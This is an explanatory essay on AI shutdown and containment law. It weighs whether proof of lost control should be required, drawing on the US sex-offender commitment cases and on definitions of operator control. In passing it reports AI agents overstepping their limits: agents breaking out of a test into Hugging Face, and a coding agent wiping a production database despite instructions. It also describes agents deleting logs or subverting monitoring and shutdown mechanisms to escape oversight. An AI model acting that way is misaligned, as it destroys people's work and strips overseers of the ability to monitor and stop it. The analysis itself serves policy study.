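# Proof of Lost Control as a Condition for Ordering a Dangerous AI System Contained or Shut Down

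## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have begun to write laws that let an official order an AI system contained or shut down. Such a law has to specify what the official must show first. Suppose an official has good reason to believe a system will cause grave harm, but the company running it answers that its engineers watch it around the clock, that it does what they tell it, and that they can stop it at any time. May the official still order it stopped?

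If danger alone is enough, the answer is yes and the company's reply is irrelevant. The reply matters only if the law also requires proof that someone has lost control. American law has a requirement like this for people. Some states can confine a sex offender indefinitely after he has served his sentence, because they expect him to offend again. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this prediction is not enough and that the state must also prove that he has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour. Without that requirement, a state could keep confining ordinary criminals who seem likely to reoffend, whom the law normally punishes for what they did and then releases.

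Loss of control appears in AI law as a *trigger*, a fact that activates a legal duty or power. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown on the basis of any one of four kinds of incident, including a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain losses of control to the state. Requiring lost control in addition to danger would give an official one more thing to prove before ordering a shutdown, whereas treating lost control as sufficient by itself gives the official another way to justify the order.

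There is little law on stopping AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven.

### Models, agents and the people who run them

The core of an AI system is a *model*, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In practice, the weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped shape, uses *system* to mean one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat interface. An *agent* is a system that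 pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision and can act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account.

The effect of a stop depends on these distinctions. An operator that halts inference on its own computers still has the weights, as does anyone else with a copy. An agent may also have started jobs on other machines that continue without it. Perez, who writes about the legal power to interrupt machines from escalators to AI, warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

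The *developer* trains the model, the *operator* runs the system, and the *user* gives it work. For the best-known systems, one company is both developer and operator. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service. An airline that puts a booking agent on its website, built on another company's model, is an operator but not a developer. If the model runs on the developer's computers, either company can stop the agent, because the airline can take it down and the developer can cut off the airline's access. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for download. Anyone who downloads them can become an operator, and the developer cannot shut down those copies.

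*Operator control* means that the people running a system know what it is doing, can direct it, can stop it and can confirm that it has stopped. A company that says it can stop its system at any time is claiming a good part of operator control. *Self-control* is separate, and means that the system keeps to its instructions without anyone stepping in. A dog that lunges at cyclists has poor self-control, but on a short lead it is still under its owner's control.

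The official's belief that a system is dangerous may also concern either its *capability*, which is what it can do, or its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in banking software during a test, that is evidence of capability. If an agent's logs show it attacking a server that nobody asked it to touch, that is evidence of propensity. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system would need both to bring about a loss of control, as well as a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to cause harm. A system can be dangerous without meeting all these conditions. A model that obediently helps a poisoner is dangerous because of what it can do for that person, even if it has no propensity to act outside its instructions and its operator can switch it off in seconds.

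### Orders, from throttling to deletion

An official worried about an AI system can order it contained or shut down. A *containment order* lets the system keep running within narrower limits. The mildest kind requires the operator to throttle the system by running it more slowly, for fewer people, or on less computing power. A stricter kind removes a capability, a tool such as internet access, or the accounts of particular users. A *shutdown order* stops the system entirely, either temporarily (a suspension) or permanently.

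Most of these steps are in the House of Representatives bill, under which the Department of Homeland Security would consider a graded set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. The measures also include moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Stopping a system can itself do damage if a hospital or a power company relies on it, and the department would have to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account.

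Deleting the weights is the most extreme measure on the scale. An operator can restart a system after a shutdown, but not after the last copy of its weights is deleted. The House of Representatives bill would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, the records that a system produces as it runs. That suits a law that allows appeals, as this one would, because a company that wins its appeal needs the weights to restart its system. Another pending bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would create a federal department with power to order potentially dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or "rendered inoperative", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. "Rendered inoperative" could cover a shutdown or a deletion.

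An order's effect can also be further along the scale than its wording specifies. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

In emergency planning, "containment" has a broader meaning. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for systems that have begun to operate outside human control. For a system that works to undermine that control, his measures escalate from closer monitoring and targeted isolation, to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, to switching off critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A government might take such measures when no one is left to receive an order. A containment order in the narrower sense is addressed to an operator and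 presumes that the operator can obey it.

### Proof, and four possible tests

The *burden of proof* is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and the party who has it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen counter, and neither of them has photographs. If the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the burn, the tenant gets the money back. If the tenant has to prove that the burn was already there, the landlord keeps it. The *standard of proof* is how convincingly the party with the burden must prove the fact. A court might require only that the tenant more likely than not made the burn, or it might require clear and convincing evidence, which is considerably more, or proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

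Who bears the burden of proof could decide the whole case, since the operator of an AI system holds the logs and the off switch. When the operator says "We can stop it at any time," the burden determines whether the official has to disprove that from outside or the operator has to back it up with tests, records and drills.

In a legal test, the *danger element* is whether serious harm is likely enough to justify an order, and the *control element* is whether control has been lost. A legislature can require danger alone, require lost control alone, accept proof of either, or require both, as American law does before a state may confine a sex offender indefinitely.

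| What the official can prove | Danger alone | Lost control alone | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger, but no loss of control | Order | No order | Order | No order |
| Grave danger and lost control | Order | Order | Order | Order |
| Lost control, but no grave danger | No order | Order | Order | No order |

The company that can stop its dangerous system at any time belongs in the top row. That row is the only one where "danger alone" and "both" give different results, so the dispute over whether to require proof of lost control in addition to danger concerns only systems that are dangerous but can't be proven to be out of control.

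The bottom row could plausibly describe a real system, such as an office assistant that has begun to ignore instructions and rewrite its own settings but can access only the meeting-room calendar. If lost control were the only test, an official could shut it down. That seems heavy-handed, unless one thinks that misbehaviour in a small matter predicts misbehaviour in a large one.

### What "loss of control" means

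A control element needs a definition of lost control, but Gruetzemacher notes that no definition is universally accepted. Bengio and colleagues say control is lost when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead said "no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 glossary keeps that wording. The change matters because a path can be clear and still ruinously expensive, for example if it means switching off a country's data centres. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on the difference between costly and impossible, arguing that governments need a response plan for when control is costly to regain, but that only preparation beforehand can help when regaining it is impossible.

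This definition sets a very high bar. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. If they were right, a law requiring both danger and loss of control in this sense would have allowed no orders at the time. It would also have withheld the power to order containment or shutdown until the operator could barely carry out the order, if at all. Their report uses the definition to assess extreme risks scientifically and makes no policy recommendations.

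Other technical definitions require less. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They distinguish this from *alignment*, the match between a system's objectives and those its developers intend, because strong enough safeguards might keep even an unaligned system under control. They also describe a scale from Charlotte Stix and colleagues (2025) in which a "deviation" has mild consequences that people can readily interrupt, "bounded" loss of control has severe consequences that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control has severe consequences that are hard to interrupt.

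The choice of definition can decide whether an incident counts as lost control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their developer was no longer steering them, but Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which makes it hard to call regaining control extremely costly or impossible.

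The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, describes loss of control in the terms closest to operator control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its description of the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

American legal texts use the phrase differently again. California's statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts among its "critical safety incidents" the "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The harm must already have happened, and the incident leads to a report to the state, not an order to stop. Under the House of Representatives bill, a system is in a loss-of-control scenario when, outside structured testing, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The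 bill's examples include altering its safety restrictions without authorisation and subverting a monitoring mechanism. The definition does not require that anyone has tried and failed to stop the system, so a system could meet it even if the company running it could halt it within a minute.

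## The lack-of-control rule in the civil commitment of people

In *civil commitment*, a court confines a person for a purpose other than punishment, usually because a mental disorder makes that person dangerous. American states have used it against sex offenders in two waves. *The Blurry Line Between "Mad" and "Bad"* (Hamilton, 2002) traces the first to the late 1930s. A number of states had abolished those laws by 1990, amid doubts that psychiatrists could predict who was dangerous or treat them effectively. The second wave began in Washington State in 1990, and seventeen states had such laws by 1997, mostly in response to murders of children or young women by people with a history of sexual violence.

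In three decisions over ten years, the Supreme Court worked out what a state must prove to commit someone indefinitely. The first decision did not require proof of lack of control.

### How control entered the law

Terry Foucha entered a couple's home with a revolver, intending to steal, and fired at police officers as he fled. In 1984 a Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a secure psychiatric hospital. Four years later, a panel there reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since he arrived. A doctor testified that Foucha had probably had a temporary drug-induced psychosis and had recovered. He still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor considered untreatable but did not count as a mental disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he posed no danger.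 Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, so the doctor's reluctance was enough to keep him in the hospital.

In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the state could not keep Foucha confined. Louisiana could hold a person acquitted by reason of insanity only for as long as he was both mentally ill and dangerous, and nobody claimed that Foucha was still ill. Justice White, writing for the majority, warned that if a personality disorder and a criminal past justified indefinite confinement, the state could also hold any convict with a similar disorder who had finished his sentence. Louisiana could have prosecuted Foucha for assault over the fights he had while confined.

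The majority depended on the fifth vote of Justice O'Connor, who wrote separately that a state might be able to detain a sane but dangerous acquittee under a narrower law, if the kind and length of detention matched the danger. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought that Foucha's was a criminal case and that the majority was wrong to apply the civil commitment precedents to it.

*Foucha* required mental illness as well as danger. Lack of control became the issue five years later, in the case of Leroy Hendricks, the first person committed under Kansas's Sexually Violent Predator Act. Kansas had passed the Act in 1994 to reach offenders who did not qualify for ordinary commitment because they had no mental disease of the usual kind. It applied to people convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence, and the state had to show that a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder made the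 person likely to commit more such offences. Hendricks had abused children repeatedly since the 1950s, and admitted that he did so whenever he was not confined. He testified that when he got "stressed out" he could not "control the urge", and that the only sure way to stop was to die.

In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hendricks's commitment by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a finding of danger, "standing alone", does not ordinarily justify indefinite confinement. The Court had approved commitment laws that also required a further factor, such as mental illness. Thomas reasoned that a legislature could use any name for this factor as long as it limited confinement to people who could not control their dangerousness. He concluded that Hendricks's admitted lack of control, together with the prediction that he would offend again, was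 enough to distinguish him from dangerous people whom the state should deal with through the criminal law.

Lack of control also helped Kansas answer the objection that it was punishing Hendricks unconstitutionally. The Constitution forbids a state to punish a person twice for the same crime, or under a law passed after he committed it. Hendricks had already served nearly ten years for his latest offences, and the Act was passed after them. The majority held that his commitment was not punishment. It was not retribution, because the Act required no finding of criminal intent and used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition. It was not meant to deter, because people who cannot adequately control their behaviour are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. To keep him, Kansas also had to prove its case again every year, beyond a reasonable doubt.

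Unlike Hendricks, Michael Crane did not concede that he was unable to control himself, and this became the main issue in his case. In January 1993 he exposed himself to an attendant at a tanning salon in Kansas. Half an hour later he went into a video shop, waited until the other customers had left, grabbed the clerk by the neck and threatened to rape her. Psychologists diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. One thought his conduct mixed the "willful and uncontrollable", but the state's experts agreed that his disorder did not impair his will enough to make him unable to control his dangerous behaviour. A jury still found that he met the Act's definition. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed because nobody had found that he was unable to control himself.

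In *Kansas v. Crane*, Crane argued that the state must prove a complete inability to control oneself, and Kansas argued that no separate inquiry into control was needed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions by seven votes to two and sent the case back. Justice Breyer, who had dissented in *Hendricks*, wrote for the majority that there must be "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior".

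In *Kansas v. Crane*, Justice Breyer declined to require a total lack of control, partly because *Hendricks* had not required it. *Hendricks* had described a disorder that made control "difficult, if not impossible", which left room for people who had some control. Most severely ill people do keep some ability to control what they do, so a test of complete inability could have prevented the commitment of highly dangerous people with severe disorders. The test would also have required a boundary that psychiatrists did not think existed. The Court quoted the American Psychiatric Association, which compared the difference between an irresistible impulse and one that a person merely fails to resist to the difference between twilight and dusk.

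Kansas's position had the opposite defect of allowing too many people to be committed. The Court cited research suggesting that 40 to 60 per cent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If a diagnosis and a prediction of danger sufficed, a state could in principle keep a large part of its prison population confined after their sentences ended. The Court therefore required difficulty of control serious enough, when considered with the diagnosis and the severity of the disorder, to distinguish the person from "the dangerous but typical recidivist". It did not quantify "serious" or define it further. It also left open whether a state may commit someone whose disorder affects his emotions but not his will.

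Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented on three grounds. First, the Court had upheld the verdict in *Hendricks* even though the jury had answered only the questions in the Kansas statute, which did not mention inability to control. In his view, a jury that finds that a disorder makes a man likely to commit more sexual violence has already found that he has difficulty controlling himself. Second, Scalia thought control was the wrong test, because a man with "a will of steel" who has the delusion that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is plainly dangerous despite his excellent self-control. Third, he asked how a judge was supposed to tell a jury what degree of inability would justify committing Crane, and whether it would be 42 per cent, three times out of ten, or just "appreciably" unable.

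Later cases support the complaint about juries. The argument from *Hendricks* is weaker than it looks, even if it reads the precedent correctly. If a disorder and a likelihood of reoffending automatically establish serious difficulty in controlling behavior, the control element excludes nobody whom the other elements don't already exclude. Antisocial personality disorder is so common in prison that this approach would bring back the problem the majority was trying to solve.

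### Why lack of control is supposed to matter

The rationale for the rule begins with the law's ordinary approach to dangerous people, which is to prohibit certain acts, threaten punishment, and intervene only after someone commits one. *Involuntary outpatient commitment* (Player, 2015), an article on court-ordered psychiatric treatment outside hospital, explains that this approach assumes most people can understand the law and obey it. When one of them breaks the law, we can say that he chose to, and the punishment expresses blame for that choice.

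A burglar with six convictions may be very likely to commit a seventh burglary, but the state must release him at the end of his sentence and can lock him up again only if it catches him and proves a new crime. If the state could confine him on a prediction, it would not have to wait for a seventh burglary or prove it, and he would lose the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Colb (2002), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*, writes that people who can control their impulses seem entitled to "succeed or fail in doing so".

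Someone who cannot control himself differs in both respects. A threat of punishment is unlikely to stop him, so waiting leaves his next victim unprotected. Waiting also doesn't respect his choice if he has no real choice to make. Colb imagines a man who feels an irresistible urge to molest every child he sees. It would be foolish to wait for him to molest the next child before confining him. Lack of control becomes a legal requirement because the state needs a reason for departing from its usual method, and that reason must not apply to every offender who is likely to offend again.

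So the control element is supposed to justify confining this person and to stop the state from using the same power on everyone else. Someone could accept one of these purposes and reject the other. A person who doubts that psychiatrists know much about the human will could still want the element as a restraint on governments, provided that it does restrain them. Someone else might accept that some people cannot control themselves but think courts are so bad at identifying them that the restraint is worthless.

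The justification also fits actual cases less well than it fits Colb's example. Kansas convicted Hendricks as a man responsible for his crimes, imprisoned him for them, and then committed him as a man who could not control himself. *Crane* makes these two positions compatible by requiring only serious difficulty in control, since a person can have enough control to deserve some blame but too little for others to rely on. But if he has some control, confining him takes away some real chance to hold back, so the argument that he has no choice to lose no longer fully applies.

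Player describes two criticisms of the lack-of-control element. One comes from Christopher Slobogin, who questions whether the people it singles out are different from other offenders. He finds little evidence that addicts, sex offenders or people with psychosis feel stronger impulses than ordinary criminals do. Burglars reoffend at least as often as sex offenders, and the desire for money or fame may drive white-collar criminals just as strongly. If he is right, the element does not match a natural division between people who can stop themselves and people who cannot.

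Stephen Morse, Eric Janus and Robert Schopp would replace the lack-of-control rule. They accept that a state may sometimes confine people to protect others, but only people who are, in Player's phrase for their view, "too sick to deserve punishment". For Morse that means people so out of touch with reality that it makes no sense to hold them responsible. A woman who attacks a stranger because she delusionally believes he is about to kill her would qualify, however firm her will. This test handles Scalia's steel-willed man better than *Crane* does, but it would probably leave out Hendricks, who knew that he was harming children. Supporters of the control element would see that as a serious gap. Morse and the others could reply that a man who understands what he is doing belongs in the criminal courts, with a longer sentence if necessary. Player would allow the outpatient orders she discusses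 on either ground, irrationality or inability to control oneself.

Both lines of criticism share the rule's premise that responsibility ought to mark the boundary. They disagree about which failure of responsibility counts and whether anyone can detect it. The Court answered the worry about detection by saying that the law of mental illness does not always need bright lines, and that the Court would elaborate the standard as cases came up. Lower courts have done most of that elaboration.

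### What counts as proof

An admission like Hendricks's is the easiest evidence to use, but few people who want to be released will testify that they can't stop themselves. Without an admission, the remaining evidence is the person's record, his diagnosis and how he has behaved when he had a reason to hold back. None of these is conclusive, and the record is the most tempting to misuse.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Tilley v. United States* (2020) shows why. A trial court had found that Donnell Tilley sexually assaulted four children between 1996 and 2009. The government sought to commit him under a 1948 law for "sexual psychopaths", people who were "not insane" but whose repeated sexual misconduct showed a dangerous "lack of power to control" their impulses. Of the two psychiatrists who examined him, one inferred that he could not control his impulses from the pattern of four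 sets of allegations, and considered it irrelevant whether he was a paedophile. The other diagnosed paedophilia, but testified that paedophiles do not simply lack control. If they did, he said, they would grab any child they saw, but "they plan, they scheme". The trial judge found that the repeated abuse proved Tilley could not control himself, and committed him indefinitely.

The appeals court struck down the whole law by two votes to one. The government argued that the law satisfied *Crane* because it mentioned control. The majority objected that the law let a court infer a lack of control from the offences alone. A man may offend repeatedly because he cannot stop or because he does not want to, and the offences look the same in either case. Judge Glickman observed that we ordinarily think repeat offenders are more to blame, not less. The government must therefore identify a mental illness,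 disorder or abnormality and show that it causes the person serious difficulty in controlling his behaviour.

A diagnosis is not sufficient proof either. *Tilley* quotes a warning from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual that a diagnosis does not necessarily show how much control a person has over the associated behaviour. Even when poor control is a feature of a disorder, a particular patient may have been able to control himself on a particular day. So the court must find that the person has a disorder and also make a finding about how it affects him.

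Judge Thompson, dissenting, did not dispute the need for the missing requirement but would have saved the law by reading it into the text. Members of Congress in 1948 had described sexual psychopaths as sick people in need of treatment, and she inferred that they meant the law to cover only people with an abnormal mental condition. She would have sent the case back for a finding on whether Tilley had such a condition and whether it seriously impaired his control.

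Conduct in custody can help to show whether a person can control himself. In *United States v. Antone* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed a man's commitment in part because the trial judge had given too little weight to his behaviour during years in prison. The federal law requires "serious difficulty in refraining from sexually violent conduct", and a man who has refrained for years has at least some evidence on his side. That evidence is imperfect because prison takes away most of what an offender might have to resist, such as contact with children for a child molester. But it is evidence about the man's own control, which a diagnosis or a list of old convictions does not provide.

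### Whether the element filters anyone out

Courts also disagree about whether control requires a separate finding, though most that have considered the question say it does not. The case note *Determination of Volitional Impairment as a Condition of Continued Involuntary Confinement* (2011) describes the leading example, *Richard S. v. Carpinello*, which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided in 2009. Richard S. had pleaded guilty to manslaughter for killing a sexual partner in 1978, and while on probation he stabbed a fifteen-year-old boy. A New York court accepted his plea of not guilty to the stabbing by reason of mental disease or defect and committed him. Decades later he argued that New York could not keep holding him without proving that he had serious difficulty controlling his behaviour.

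The Second Circuit agreed with him that *Crane* applied. It rejected a lower federal court's view that the rule was confined to sexually violent predator laws, because *Crane* elaborated a general standard for commitment that also covered people acquitted by reason of insanity. But it agreed with New York that no separate finding on control was necessary. It read *Crane* as defining the kind of illness required, one severe enough to make control seriously difficult, rather than adding a new element to illness and danger. Under that reading, evidence of a sufficiently severe disorder also proved the difficulty.

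Richard S. stayed confined partly on evidence that he was "unable or unwilling" to recognise or avoid the situations that led him to violence. The control element is meant to separate people who are unable to control themselves from those who are unwilling, whom Crane regards as typical recidivists, but that phrase covers both. The Second Circuit was reviewing only whether the state court's decision was unreasonable, and it also relied on his serious disorder and his refusal of treatment. Still, a court that treats control as part of the definition of the disorder never has to reject the state's case on good evidence of self-control alone.

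*Construing Crane*, a comment in a University of Pennsylvania law journal, argues that this reading is wrong and that *Crane* requires a separate finding of lack of control. Some legislatures have written such a requirement into statute. Kansas amended its Act so that the definition of a sexually violent predator now includes serious difficulty in controlling dangerous behaviour, and the federal statute contains a similar phrase. Under these statutes, a person found to be disordered and dangerous cannot be committed without proof of that difficulty as well.

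Colb predicted within days of the decision that juries would not do so. Most people will say that a man who has molested children three times is not normal and cannot easily control his impulses, and the Kansas law did not require psychiatrists to agree. On this view, the new element would satisfy the Supreme Court without changing who gets locked up.

The figures in *Construing Crane* do not refute her. By 2006 states had detained or committed more than 3,646 people under sexually violent predator laws, and by 2007 only 250 of those committed had been released, according to a newspaper count it cites. Those figures show that commitment often lasts for life. They do not measure how many people the control element kept from being committed, because they leave out the cases that prosecutors never brought or juries rejected, and do not record which element decided those cases. Hamilton reports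 that Washington committed about one per cent of the sex offenders it released in the first seven years of its law. Something evidently limited commitments there, but it cannot have been the control element in its present form, because that period ended before *Crane*.

*Construing Crane* points out that there is no generally accepted method for measuring impairment of the will, so it is hard to see how the lack-of-control element could filter cases consistently. The paper proposes treating "serious difficulty" in controlling behavior as a legal standard, defined by the community's sense of what self-control requires. Experts would describe how a person behaves and what bears on his control, but would not say whether he meets the standard, and the judge would tell the jury that no accepted test exists. This would be honest with jurors, but it also means that two juries could hear the same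 evidence and reach different answers without either being wrong.

The older requirement of mental illness has had clearer effects, because doctors can sometimes agree that an illness has gone. *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis* (2023) discusses *State v. Edwards* (2022), in which a Louisiana trial court ordered the release of an insanity acquittee whose psychotic symptoms had resolved, despite clear and convincing evidence that he was still a danger to the public. The state's supreme court let the order stand. Antisocial personality disorder was not by itself a mental illness that could justify keeping him. The case applied *Foucha* thirty years after it was decided, and it shows that requiring a second element besides dangerousness can force a state to free someone it has good reason to fear. In a petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Louisiana prosecutors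 Connick, Butler and Allemand (2023) asked the justices to overrule *Foucha* or substantially modify it, so that states could keep holding acquittees who had regained their sanity but had shown by their conduct in custody that they were still dangerous.

### Confinement without lost control

Even in America, the state can confine some dangerous people without showing that they have trouble controlling themselves. The most common case is detention before trial. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let judges hold arrested people because they were dangerous. Louisiana relied on *Salerno* when it tried to keep Foucha confined, but the Court explained why that decision did not support the state's case.

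The federal law applied only to people arrested for very serious crimes. The government first had to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person had committed the crime. Then, at a full hearing with both sides present, it had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release could reasonably assure the public's safety. A separate statute kept detention short by limiting the time before trial. After the trial, the person would either go to prison as a convicted criminal or go free. Louisiana's law had none of these limits, required the state to prove nothing, and allowed confinement for life.

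The protection in *Salerno* comes from a short time limit and from the requirement that nothing milder would work. The second protection concerns whether others can control the danger, not whether the detainee has self-control. The government must use a curfew, a monitoring bracelet or supervision by a relative if that would keep the public safe, even if the person has no willpower. If none of them would, it may detain someone who is entirely capable of obeying the law. *Salerno* is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that a person who can choose must always have the chance to choose. It suggests that the law will temporarily deny that chance when a trial is coming and the danger is grave.

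Quarantine omits the control element for a different reason. In *Hendricks*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the commitment of an untreatable offender to the isolation of a person with an untreatable and highly contagious disease, and cited a 1902 decision that had allowed quarantine. Thomas used the comparison to show that confinement without treatment need not be punishment, but it does not help explain the role of control. A person with tuberculosis may have excellent self-control and wish nobody any harm, yet he can infect a stranger by breathing near her. The threat of punishment can do little to prevent this, and the argument for waiting until he makes a bad choice does not apply, because the harm does not depend on a decision to harm anyone.

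Other countries do not require proof of lost control even for the sex offenders to whom American courts apply the rule. Queensland's Dangerous Prisoners (Sexual Offenders) Act 2003 allows a court to keep a sex offender in detention after his sentence if there is an unacceptable risk that he will commit another serious sexual offence. The state need not prove a mental disorder or any difficulty with control. In *Fardon v Attorney-General* (2004), the High Court of Australia upheld the Act by six votes to one. The main dispute was whether a legislature could give a court this task without damaging the court's institutional integrity. The majority thought it could, given the hearing, the evidence and the judge's freedom to order supervised release instead. In 2010, however, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found Robert Fardon's continued detention arbitrary, in part because he remained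 in prison under the same regime without a new conviction. This finding is close to the American concern that confinement for danger can become a second punishment.

Canada falls in between. A Canadian judge can declare a convicted person a *dangerous offender*, which may lead to imprisonment with no fixed end. In *R v Boutilier* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the judge must first find a high likelihood of harmful reoffending and conduct that is intractable, meaning that the offender is unable to surmount it. The judge must also consider whether future treatment might change him. Intractability resembles serious difficulty in control, but the judge doesn't have to trace it to a mental disorder, and it lasts, whereas an uncontrollable urge might be brief. Because the designation comes at sentencing for a crime that the state has just proved, Canada uses intractability to decide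 which convicted people an ordinary sentence can't adequately deal with, and doesn't need it to explain why it is confining someone without a new conviction.

These examples make it difficult to defend the volitional control requirement as a general rule for confining dangerous people. Governments confine some without proof of lost control when the detention is brief, when the danger does not come from the person's choices, or, in Australia, when a court considers the risk too high. The case for the requirement is strongest where American courts apply it, to people who have already served their sentences, may be confined indefinitely, and could still be punished if they offended again. The rationale that should carry over to AI systems is that proof of lost control identifies the cases in which the threat of punishment no longer protects the public because the person cannot heed it.

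## Whose control: the operator's or the system's own

When a court asks whether a sex offender has lost control, it can only mean control over himself, because nobody else was directing him. An AI system usually has a company directing it. An official who calls a system "out of control" may therefore mean that it no longer follows its instructions or that the company can no longer direct or stop it, and either can be true without the other.

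Aviation has the same ambiguity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that "loss of control" there can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, or that the remote pilot of a drone can no longer command it. A gust can blow a drone off course while its radio link still works, and a drone whose link has failed may keep flying as its pilot programmed it to.

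Published definitions of lost control over AI treat the two meanings differently. The EU's Code of Practice describes a loss of operator control. Its fuller wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, lists deception and resistance to goal modification as possible sources of the risk. On that wording, a failure of self-control may cause a loss of control but isn't one by itself. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal accepts either meaning. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, covers a system that acts against its instructions or subverts a shutdown mechanism. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, requires both. IST's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model straying so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results.

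These differences affect which real incidents count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped an entire production database, the live records a business runs on, after it was explicitly told to change nothing. Regaining control was simple. They think the Code's definition covers the incident because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report does not cover it, because there was a clear path to regaining control.

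### Why the two come apart

Of the two meanings, self-control is closer to what *Crane* requires, because *Crane* also concerns the source of the danger, not its keeper. But *Crane* separates people who cannot stop themselves from people who do not want to, and that distinction is hard to apply to software. The nearest equivalent is Stix and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and "pure malfunctions". An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a file path has malfunctioned, whereas one that deletes its logs so that nobody will interrupt its work is misaligned, because it is competently pursuing an objective its developers did not intend.

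Only the malfunctioning agent resembles a man with poor control over himself. The other agent is more like Justice Scalia's man with a will of steel, and it is probably more dangerous because it may work around whatever the operator puts in its way. A law that copied the volitional control requirement literally might exempt that agent. Defining self-control as staying within instructions and limits would cover both agents, since neither does so. But "self-control" would then describe only how reliable a system is, not whether it has a will or could have chosen otherwise.

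An operator can lose control of a system whose self-control remains perfect. Uuk and colleagues describe "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing it. A hospital might let a system schedule all its operations and dismiss the staff who used to do it. Two years later the system has never departed from its instructions, but none of the remaining staff could check its schedules or run the hospital without it. In "active" loss of control, the system's own behaviour circumvents or opposes human oversight, so when its self-control fails, the operator loses control too.

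Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that it can be lost at a low level without being lost at a higher one. For example, an engineer may be unable to correct an agent's individual purchases while the finance department can still freeze the company card.

### Five questions about operator control

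Operator control is a bundle of separate abilities. Chin and colleagues describe a loop with three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. A technical specification from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers how far people can observe a system's state, and how control passes from one party to another and at what cost. For an official deciding whether a company really controls its system, the bundle divides into five questions:

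1. Does the operator know what the system is doing?
2. Can the operator give it a command?
3. Does the system obey?
4. Can the operator stop it without its obedience?
5. Can the operator confirm that no copy is still running?

This is an analytic division and not a legal test, though published definitions contain something close to most of it.

Knowledge comes first because an operator can make little use of the other abilities without it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, OpenAI had no reason to use its means of halting those agents, however good they were, because it did not know the attack was its own.

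To give a command, someone needs a working channel, the authority to use it, and enough time. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. A channel can also fail by being open to everyone. In a case he cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The owner had no control over that agent, even though it obeyed a stop command at once.

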